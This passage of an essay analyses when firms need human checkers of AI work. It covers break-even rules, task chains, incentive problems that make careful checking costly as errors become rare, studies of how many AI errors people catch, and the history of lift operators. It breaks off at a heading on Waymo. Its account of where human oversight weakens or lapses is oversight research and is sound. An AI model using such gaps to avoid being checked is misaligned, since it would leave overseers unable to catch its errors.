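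One reason for the difference is that developers can train a model on millions of problems when a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speedup might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

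### A gap that moves to harder tasks

For a task of fixed length, the gap between what AI can do and what people can trust it to do is closing quickly. An AI with a one-hour horizon fails half of one-hour tasks. One with a 27-hour horizon fails 2.5% of them under the constant-rate model and 9% under the falling-rate model. If the $400 job is a one-hour software task with clear instructions, checking it would still be worthwhile at either error rate, since both exceed the break-even rate of 1.56%. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the error rate will fall below break-even in less than three months under the constant-rate model and in about 16 months under the falling-rate model.

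But users also give better models longer tasks. If a firm moves from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks as the horizon grows, its agents will fail half the time both before and after the move. Its supervisors might reasonably conclude that AI is no more reliable than before, even though the agents now rarely fail at one-hour tasks. More of a person's work also depends on each result, so a failure can waste more work, and a $5 check is unlikely to be enough.

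The same data can therefore support both *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor. The old tasks support *AI 2027*, because errors on them have fallen steeply in a short time without each firm having to collect years of examples. This counts against the view that reliability improves only through slow experience in each sector, though most of the evidence comes from software. The new tasks, which still need people, support Narayanan and Kapoor, as does the little progress that their Princeton group found on GAIA. Their prediction of more control work can hold even if people stop supervising a given task, as long as firms keep finding harder tasks for which supervision is worth paying for.

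The two camps also extrapolate differently. OpenAI's agents failed 77% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 54% in October. If the failure rate kept falling by 23 percentage points every seven months, it would reach zero in about 16 months. If it kept falling by the same proportion, about 30% every seven months, it would take almost six years to reach 1.56%. A straight line through the reliability scores that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan measured would reach 100% in three years, but they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Two measurements from OpenAI alone can't settle which extrapolation is right, and a breakthrough in self-correction could make reliability rise faster than either predicts.

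The uneven progress gives some support to Catalini and colleagues, whose argument requires only that AI become cheap and useful in work that people struggle to check, even if its reliability keeps improving. The evidence suggests that AI is improving fastest where a program can mark the answer, and that it remains weaker where someone has to judge whether a research idea is good or a report has found what matters. Firms also find it hardest to measure the error rate in that second kind of work, so a firm may stop checking because it sees few errors, even though it has no cheap way to find them.

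## Do more reliable systems need fewer human checkers?

The break-even rule implies that a firm should check less as its AI makes fewer errors. Economists who also consider work done in a chain of steps and the pay needed to keep checkers attentive find that human checking can fall suddenly, or even rise, as AI improves. Checking can also stop entirely while errors are still worth looking for.

### One check for a whole chain

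Much work consists of steps that have to happen in order. A data scientist fetches data, analyses it and drafts a report. If AI does all three steps, the scientist can check each result or only the report. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "chain" for a run of AI steps that a human checks only at the end.

In their model, the AI completes each step with some probability *q*, and failures are independent. A person spends time *t* on prompting the AI and checking the final output. If the check reveals a failure, the AI starts the chain again. The expected human time is

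*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Adding a step to the chain doesn't lengthen the check, but it makes a failure more likely.

Suppose an AI does a task in three steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and a check takes 10 minutes. On average, checking every step takes 3 × 10 / 0.95, or 31.6 minutes, while checking only the end takes 10 / 0.95³, or 11.7 minutes. Below a success rate of about 58% per step, checking only the end takes longer than checking every step, because the AI has to redo all three steps so often and each attempt needs another check.

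The firm could also check after the second and third steps. If doing the work by hand would take even longer, three checks take the least time when the success rate is below 50%, two when it is between 50% and 62%, and one when it is higher. Raising the success rate from 49% to 63% therefore removes two of the three checkpoints. Raising it further to 99% does not remove the last one, though it cuts the average checking time from 40 minutes to about 10.

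Chains can include steps that AI does badly, so the lack of a check on a step doesn't mean the AI is good at it. In one of the paper's examples, a person needs 25 minutes for the first step, 6 for the second and 8 for the third. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Taken alone, the second step should stay with the person, because getting it right with the AI would take almost 12 minutes of prompting and checking. Yet giving all three steps to the AI and checking only the last takes 15.6 minutes, compared with 35.4 if each step is assigned separately to whichever of the two takes less time.

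Better AI can also increase the time people spend supervising. Another of the paper's examples has an easy step, which takes a person 8 minutes, and a hard one, which takes 6. The cheapest arrangements work out as follows:

| AI success on easy / hard step | Cheapest arrangement | Minutes of work by hand | Minutes of prompting and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / under 0.1% | Person does both | 14 | 0 |
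| 60% / 0.4% | AI does the easy step | 6 | 6.7 |
| 90% / 31% | AI does the easy step | 6 | 4.4 |
| 93% / 45% | AI does both, with one check | 0 | 9.6 |
| 99% / 90% | AI does both, with one check | 0 | 4.5 |

Between the third and fourth rows, total human time falls slightly but supervision time more than doubles, because the person stops doing the hard step and starts checking the AI's attempts at it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of shift from doing work to controlling it. In the example, the extra supervision lasts only until the AI becomes reliable at the hard step too.

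Every chain in the model must end with a check, so the last one always remains. The break-even rule, however, removes that check in the first section's $400 job once each step of a three-step chain succeeds about 99.5% of the time.

The model also assumes that a final check finds every failure and takes no longer than a check of the last step alone. Demirer and colleagues note that chains would still save time if the final check took somewhat longer for each added step. In the three-step example, a 30-minute final check would take 35 minutes on average, including repeats after failures, which is longer than checking every step. Errors may also be harder to find in finished work. If a checker finds 80% of errors at each step but only half of them at the end, 7.7% of the accepted work is wrong with one check, compared with 3.1% with three.

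### Evidence from occupations

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in O*NET, a US database of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. They used records of conversations with Claude to identify the tasks people gave to AI, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They repeated two of their three tests on 525 business processes for which practitioners had recorded the order of the steps.

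Tasks done by AI came in runs that averaged 1.45 tasks in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the tasks at random, but long runs were rare. A task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if an adjacent task did, after the researchers adjusted for the occupational group or the type of activity. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference.

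The model also predicts that firms will use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered through a workflow. The results for business processes fit this prediction, but the effect in occupations was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues had reported a significant effect in occupations in a February 2026 version of the paper.

These are correlations, and none of them measures checking. The records can show that AI did two neighbouring tasks, but not whether a person looked at the first result before the AI started the second. They are stronger evidence that AI use spreads to neighbouring tasks than that checkpoints disappear.

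### When the quality of each task multiplies

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of production in which a failure at one task can ruin the whole product. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to automation. In their model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and a worker who hands some tasks to a machine can spend more time on the rest.

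Suppose a product is worth $1,000 multiplied by the quality scores of three tasks, where 1 is perfect. A worker who does all three at 0.8 produces $512 of value. If AI takes over two of them at 0.95, the value rises to $722. Improving the worker's remaining task from 0.8 to 0.9 would have added $64 before and now adds $90. If the worker uses the extra time to raise that task to 0.95, the product is worth $857.

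Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They also argue that forecasts based on the share of tasks exposed to AI overstate how many workers it will displace. In 2015, David Autor made a similar point about earlier automation. He wrote that making some steps cheaper or more reliable raises "the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

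The remaining human task needn't be supervision, since it might be meeting clients. But multiplication also affects what a check is worth, because an error in one step wastes good work in the others. Suppose a ten-step job is worth $1,000 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise, and AI succeeds at each step with probability *q*. A checker who finds and repairs every error in one step adds $1,000 × (1 − *q*) × *q*⁹ on average:

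| Success rate per step | Value of checking one step |
|---|---|
| 70% | $12 |
| 80% | $27 |
| 90% | $39 |
| 95% | $32 |
| 99% | $9 |
| 99.9% | $1 |

When the AI is unreliable, checking one step achieves little because another step will probably ruin the job anyway. The check becomes more valuable as the other steps improve, then loses value as errors in the checked step become rare. A $20 check is worth paying for only when each step's success rate is between about 76% and 97.5%. In longer jobs, a check is most valuable at a higher success rate, which is 99% for a job with 100 steps. Better AI can therefore increase the demand for checks on long jobs long after short jobs stop needing them.

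Workers in general also stop benefiting once AI can do most of the tasks that held production back. In the model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), automation raises the total wage bill while labour is scarce, but the wage bill later peaks and falls even as output keeps growing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that total labour income can collapse near full automation even if average pay in the remaining human jobs holds up or rises. High pay for a few supervisors would therefore not show that many people still had such jobs.

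### Paying people to stay vigilant

A check is useful only if the checker pays attention, and an employer often can't tell whether they do. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox, in which motivating people to check AI carefully becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

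The cause is easiest to see when a firm pays a checker *W* for each correct result and nothing for a wrong one. A checker who approves everything is right whenever the AI is, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. A careful checker also corrects a share *d* of the AI's errors, which raises the probability to 1 − *p* + *p* × *d*. Care therefore raises the checker's expected pay by *p* × *d* × *W*. If the effort costs the checker *e*, it is worth making only if

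*W* ≥ *e* / (*p* × *d*)

If checking a result takes effort worth $1 and catches 80% of errors, the firm must pay the checker $25 per correct result when the AI errs 5% of the time, and $1,250 when it errs 0.1% of the time. At the lower error rate, a checker who approved everything would still collect an average of $1,248.75 per result.

The formula follows from the set-up in Yin, Su and Li's *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). They prove that when pay depends linearly on the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

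If each missed error costs the firm $1,000, its average cost per item, including missed errors, is:

| AI's error rate | Paying for correct results | No checker | If the firm could pay $1 for effort directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $32 | $100 | $21 |
| 5% | $35 | $50 | $11 |
| 3% | $47 | $30 | $7 |
| 1% | $127 | $10 | $3 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1 | $1.20 |

If the firm could observe checkers' effort and pay for it, it would keep using them until the error rate fell to 0.125%. Because it has to pay for correct results instead, it stops at about 4%. Between those two rates, the firm uses no checkers, even though a careful check costs much less than the errors it would prevent.

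The table also shows why a firm might prefer a worse AI, one of the responses Bastani and Cachon describe. As long as the firm employs a checker, an AI that errs 10% of the time is slightly cheaper than one that errs 5%. Other firms may delay adopting AI, or use it alone and accept occasional failures.

This finding depends on the checker caring only about money and effort, and on the firm being unable to impose fines. A fine for each wrong result would create the same incentive without rewarding the checker for the AI's accuracy. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be $1,250, which many workers couldn't afford. The threat of losing a job or professional licence may have the same effect, particularly for doctors and accountants. Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms alone can sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

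### Better ways to pay checkers

Random audits of correctness don't solve the problem, because if the firm verifies one result in ten and pays only for those, it must pay ten times as much for each. Yin and colleagues show that paying checkers for agreeing with one another also fails. They prove that the cost of any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final results grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

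Some rules are much cheaper at realistic error rates, though. Suppose a checker receives a bonus only if a batch of 1,000 results contains no errors. At an AI error rate of 0.1%, a careful checker earns the bonus 82% of the time and a careless one 37% of the time. A bonus of about $2,200, or $2.20 per result, is enough to make care worthwhile. But the firm has to find out whether all 1,000 results were correct, and 18% of careful checkers lose the bonus through bad luck. At an error rate of 0.001%, the bonus would need to be about $126,000.

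Paying for each error caught is cheaper still. The reward must also be $1,250 at an error rate of 0.1%, but the firm pays it only about once in 1,250 results, so the average cost is $1 per result. However, a checker may wait months for a payment and has a strong incentive to report correct work as wrong, so someone else has to confirm each reported error.

Yin and colleagues recommend that the firm deliberately change some of the AI's answers to wrong ones and pay the checker a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of results contain a planted error, a bonus of $25 gives the checker enough reason to examine every result, at an average cost of $1 per result. That cost doesn't depend on how often the AI errs.

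Planted errors work only if checkers can't tell them from real ones. A firm can reuse the AI's past mistakes, but a very reliable AI makes few. The firm can invent errors instead, but these may not resemble the AI's natural ones, and checkers may learn to look for the invented kind. The firm also has to remove every planted error that checkers miss, which is especially important in documents such as medical records.

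An audit can instead examine the checker's work. An employer might require an accountant to record the figures they recalculated. The employer could then repeat a sample of the calculations. This gives evidence of effort even when the AI made no errors. It works less well for a reviewer who reads an essay and finds nothing wrong, because careful reading may leave no record.

Bastani and Cachon also recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI errs 1% of the time. If its errors could be anywhere, a firm that pays for correct results must pay $125 for every item. If all the errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the work, the error rate there is 10%, so the firm pays $12.50 for each of those items, or $1.25 averaged over all of them. Informative confidence ratings, like those in Ahuja's finance tests, could help the firm identify that tenth.

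### Checkers who stop too early

Even a small improvement in AI can make a worker abruptly stop checking it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who decide whether to use AI and how carefully to check it. Small differences in workers' ability can lead to very different choices, even when everyone is rational and judges the AI correctly.

A more reliable AI can lead to worse results if it makes a worker stop checking. Suppose a worker loses $50 for each error that gets through, a check costs $1 of effort, and the worker finds 80% of errors. Checking is worthwhile for the worker when the AI errs 2.6% of the time but not when it errs 2.4% of the time. If the AI improves from 2.6% to 2.4%, the worker stops checking, and the share of results with an error rises from 0.52% to 2.4%. A colleague who finds 90% of errors would keep checking, and the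 share would fall slightly, from 0.26% to 0.24%.

Workers may also misjudge the AI. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), people divide their time between doing each project well and completing more projects. If they judge the AI correctly, a better AI improves their total performance. If they overrate it, they reduce their effort too much, and over some range a better AI lowers total performance. If they underrate it, they still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

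Qi and Wang recommend correcting workers' beliefs about the AI and, in some cases, charging them part of the cost of using it. Correcting beliefs is especially useful when workers overrate the AI. It wouldn't help the rational worker in the previous example, who already knows the error rate but needs a larger personal stake in the result.

These papers present mathematical models, and their numerical examples don't measure how often people behave this way. But the models do show that a firm can't infer how much checking gets done from how many checkers it employs.

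### When too many cases reach the reviewers

A firm that keeps experts on call for risky cases has to decide how risky a case must be before an expert sees it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a team of fixed size that can fall behind, and an AI that goes through periods of making more errors than usual, for example because customers or fraudsters have changed their behaviour.

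The best policy raises the risk threshold as the queue grows, so more cases go through without review. It lowers the threshold when the AI becomes less reliable, which improves safety but lengthens the queue. These responses conflict when an unreliable AI sends the team so many cases that reviewers fall behind. If workload and unreliability are high enough together, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing indefinitely.

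Suppose ten reviewers can each handle 12 cases an hour. If an AI processes 4,000 cases an hour and passes 2% to the reviewers, they receive 80 and can keep up. The AI then improves and passes on only 1%, but the firm uses it for 12,000 cases an hour. The reviewers now receive 120, which is all they can handle. If the AI becomes less reliable and passes on 1.5% at this higher volume, the queue grows by 60 cases an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 480 cases are waiting, or four hours' work for the whole team.

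The firm needs more reviewers even though its AI sends them a smaller share of cases than it did at first. If the firm can't hire them in time, it can slow its service or let riskier cases through without review. The second option reduces human review because the firm doesn't have enough reviewers, at a time when its AI is least reliable.

### When supervision falls, rises or collapses

The hours people spend supervising depend on how much work the AI does, how many checks each piece of work needs, and how long each check takes. In the three-step chain, replacing three checks with one cuts the average checking time by 63%, so total supervision time falls unless the firm produces more than 2.7 times as much work. Supervision time is most likely to fall if AI already does the work, customers don't want much more of it, and a short final check is enough.

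Human supervision increases when AI takes over work that people used to do themselves but still needs frequent checks. It can also increase when AI makes a product so cheap that people buy much more of it, or when improvements elsewhere increase the loss from a remaining error. These increases are temporary if the error rate keeps falling on the same kind of work. They can last longer if firms keep moving AI to harder or longer jobs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

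Supervision can collapse while checks are still worthwhile if employers can't observe effort, errors are rare and hard to predict, and pay depends only on correct results. Catalini and colleagues also predict that supervision will be removed too early, but by a different route. The collapse described here can happen even at a firm that bears the full cost of every error, so liability alone wouldn't prevent it. The firm would also need an affordable way to reward attention, such as planted errors, or an automatic checker that needs no incentive.

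## How well do human supervisors catch errors?

Paying checkers to be careful helps only if careful people can find the errors. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 1,000 results wrong. If a checker finds 90% of the errors, two wrong results reach customers, and dismissing the checker would raise that number to 20. If the checker finds only 25%, 15 wrong results reach customers, and dismissing the checker would add five. A firm with the second checker gains little safety from supervision, so if it ended supervision, that would be poor evidence that its AI had become reliable.

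### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people often supervise machines poorly. It deals mainly with the operators of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. An operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. But skills fade without use, and people learn how a plant behaves mainly by controlling it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have the same skills.

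Taking over also requires knowing the current situation. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to a sudden alarm doesn't get this preparation.

Even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a firm installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to tell which of its decisions are wrong.

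Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, and that engineers design automatic systems to fail obviously. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, might need the largest investment in operator training. She advised against making a system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues recommend could also make checkers stop trusting the AI if they mistake those errors for its own.

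Her half-hour limit concerns watching for rare events, so it applies most directly to people who monitor agents as they run. Someone who reviews finished work doesn't have to wait for something to happen and can take as long as the job allows.

### How many errors people find

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested how well people find errors in the work of an agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the correct answer.

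The second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the summaries, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

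For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the agent's standard log. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 73% of answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new display. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either one. The improvement came entirely from correct answers. Participants rejected two of 24 with the log and none with the new display. The new display also cut the average time to catch an error from 271 seconds to 230. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, it raised their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

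These studies are small, but the participants knew they were supposed to look for mistakes, and mistakes were common. Checkers at work usually have less reason to be suspicious. Doctors did worse in an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), described in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. At a catch rate of 25%, the $5 check on the first section's $400 job would be worthwhile only if the AI erred more than 5% of the time.

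The break-even formula also leaves out false alarms, which matter more as errors become rare. Suppose people use the standard log to check 1,000 answers, 20 of which are wrong. At the rates in the third study, they would catch about 11 wrong answers and reject about 82 correct ones. The false-alarm rate is imprecise because it is based on only two false alarms, but a display that reduces false alarms could be valuable even if it doesn't help people find more errors.

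### Choosing what people check

A firm may get more from its checkers by giving them only the cases in which they are likely to do better than the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with fact-checking. They first had 1,501 people in the United States judge 30 statements each, drawn from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. They could search the web, which the model couldn't, and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement plus a chance of winning $20. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on new participants:

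| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

People given the final say on every statement did no better than the AI alone. When the AI was confident, they would have done better to copy its answer. When it put the odds at 50%, they were right 62% of the time. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to give people the rest. Showing people the AI's estimate for those statements added only 0.2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

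The main problem was overconfidence. Participants gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own evidence, and 16% of the statements they rated as definitely true were false. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was completely uncertain, but this made little difference to their accuracy.

The policy works only if the AI's confidence is informative, and the researchers had adjusted GPT-4o's estimates to match how often statements were true. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how many checkers a firm needs. When the confident cases are automated, nobody catches the AI's confident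 mistakes, which may be acceptable in fact-checking but not in a hospital.

Experienced professionals have this difficulty too. In a study of hundreds of radiologists, the AI did better than roughly three quarters of them, yet those who could use it performed about the same on average as those who couldn't. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* gives two reasons from Moehring, who worked on both experiments. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, and they treated it as independent evidence even though it was often based on the same information they had. A slightly weaker AI that uses different information might therefore help them more.

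The broader evidence follows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Their update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

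In some of the experiments the person outperformed the AI, and many of the tasks involved creating something rather than checking it, so this result doesn't mean that adding a human reviewer usually makes an AI worse. A firm also may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. Combinations did relatively well when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't establish the cause. The pattern fits the fact-checking results.

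### Does relying on AI erode skill?

Some of the best evidence on Bainbridge's claim that skills fade comes from colonoscopies. Doctors use them to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly measured doctors' performance without AI after they had become used to it. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

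A fall of six percentage points would be serious, but AI may not have caused all of it. The study had no comparison group, and the mix of patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

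A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start.

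The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline, and its measure would miss a loss of skill at spotting the smallest growths. Learning with AI may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. The evidence from colonoscopy is therefore mixed, and it concerns how well doctors work without AI, whereas a supervisor needs to recognise when the AI is wrong.

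### Why people miss errors, and what helps

Checkers may miss errors because they aren't paying attention, and suitable rewards can help. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) had 180 people classify distorted images with advice from an AI. Some participants earned a bonus for classifying an image correctly by themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low. They followed bad advice less often, and their results improved. A flat bonus for every independent answer backfired because people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

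Even attentive supervisors may lack the information they need, and an explanation from the AI often doesn't supply it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after they saw a biased answer from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce the harm. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Both findings could be true if explanations help people accept good advice but not reject bad advice.

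Omissions are especially hard to catch because the error is not visible in the text under review. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one AI judge flagged 16% of clinical notes that lacked an important fact, but also 12% of complete notes. A better method listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then looked for each one in the note. It flagged 37% of the incomplete notes and 6% of the complete ones. Human reviewers could work from a similar list, though the study tested the method only on AI judges.

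*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with an AI's mistakes. It also describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI. There is little evidence that training helps people catch these mistakes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions research suggesting that AI may help doctors more if they also learn how it works, but this does not show that they would catch more of its errors.

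Finally, checkers may not have enough time. Data & Society describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two birth cities of US presidents are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, probably longer than answering the question by hand. Better navigation can shorten the search, as in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, and selective review leaves more time for the doubtful cases. When a plant can fail within seconds, Bainbridge thought only an automatic response was adequate.

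### When human checking works

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society study by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, lists four requirements for effective supervision: knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. Companies usually provide for intervention but neglect knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh explain that a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. A supervisor who can't tell when to press the button may still get the blame.

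A case from a biology laboratory shows why checking only the answer may not be enough. An AI agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. The result passed the laboratory's automatic test only because that fly happened to move at about the average speed. The team discovered the mistake when it reviewed the agent's method.

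A supervisor who knows the subject can sometimes check the method without reading everything the agent did. In another task, an agent had to analyse how flies walk, and the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates them, so if the two lines didn't move in opposite directions, something had already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it can miss errors. If the agent confuses two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label shifts by one frame and the plot still looks plausible.

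Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also want employers to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent or have it redo the work. They base these recommendations on fieldwork and didn't measure how much the changes would raise the catch rate. They argue that people will always have to supervise agents because better agents will still fail sometimes. The break-even rule doesn't support that conclusion, since some failures are too rare or too mild to justify a check.

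Human checking has had its clearest success in medical dictation. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, so they can spot a wrong drug name on the page and correct it quickly. Omissions are harder to spot, according to the same review.

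Human checking is therefore most useful when the checker knows something the AI doesn't, the error leaves a visible trace, and the checker has the time and authority to correct it. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to expect supervision to last in such jobs while AI still makes frequent errors. If a hospital stopped correcting dictated notes before adding them to its records, many more notes would soon contain harmful errors, unless the software had improved a great deal. But if a company dismissed checkers who only skim an AI agent's own account of its work, its error rate might change little, whether the agent was good or bad.

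## When operators were removed from lifts, vehicles and medical tests

Companies have removed human operators from lifts, cars and at least one medical test, and the machine's error rate alone rarely determined when they did so. Some operators stayed for decades after a machine could do much of their job, while others were removed before anyone could prove that the machine was safe without them.

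### Lifts

Engineers developed push-button control between 1886 and 1895, making trained lift operators unnecessary, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. By the early 1900s, passengers were operating the lifts themselves in private houses and small apartment buildings. Yet in 1953 a single Chicago union still represented 4,000 operators and starters (the dispatchers who controlled when lifts left), according to a news report in the Pessimists Archive.

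Part of this delay was technical. Early push-button lifts served one caller at a time, which worked in a house but not in a crowded office lobby. An operator could collect passengers along the way, stop level with each floor and hold the doors for latecomers. Engineers automated these tasks one at a time. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an Otis team that finished one of the first automatic traffic control systems in early 1925. Stephen Nichols, a lift engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Houses had had operatorless lifts for decades by then, so the 1950 date makes sense only for large commercial buildings.

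Passengers also had to accept the change. Gray told a podcast quoted by Gizmodo that early passengers would step into an automatic lift, see nobody at the controls and walk out to look for the operator. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* explains that operators stayed partly because they still had essential tasks and partly because they made passengers feel safe.

A 1945 strike by New York's lift operators explains only part of the switch to automatic lifts, though Gizmodo presents it as the turning point. The strike kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, which gave building owners a strong reason to want lifts that didn't need operators. But in 1953 manufacturers named Chicago, not New York, as the leader in fully automatic office lifts, and the Empire State Building still employed 100 operators for its 74 lifts in the 1960s.

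The Empire State Building's managers eventually switched to automatic lifts to save wages. They planned to have 58 of them by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That is about $6,150 a year for each job. If operators had cost half as much, the lifts would have taken ten years to pay for themselves, and the managers might have waited, even though the lifts would have been just as safe.

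Some of the human work moved elsewhere. Operators gradually became more like concierges, who helped passengers find the right floor. In one Manhattan apartment building, the doorman watched the lifts on a screen in the lobby and threw out strangers. Technicians still inspect and repair lifts, which is a form of audit. But the occupation nearly vanished. The economist James Bessen compared the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found that lift operator was the only one that had disappeared mainly because of automation.

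Engineers could make lifts reliable without operators or broader machine intelligence because they had made the lift's task so narrow. A lift moves along a fixed shaft, stops at a known set of floors and can stay where it is if something blocks the door.

### Waymo's empty cars

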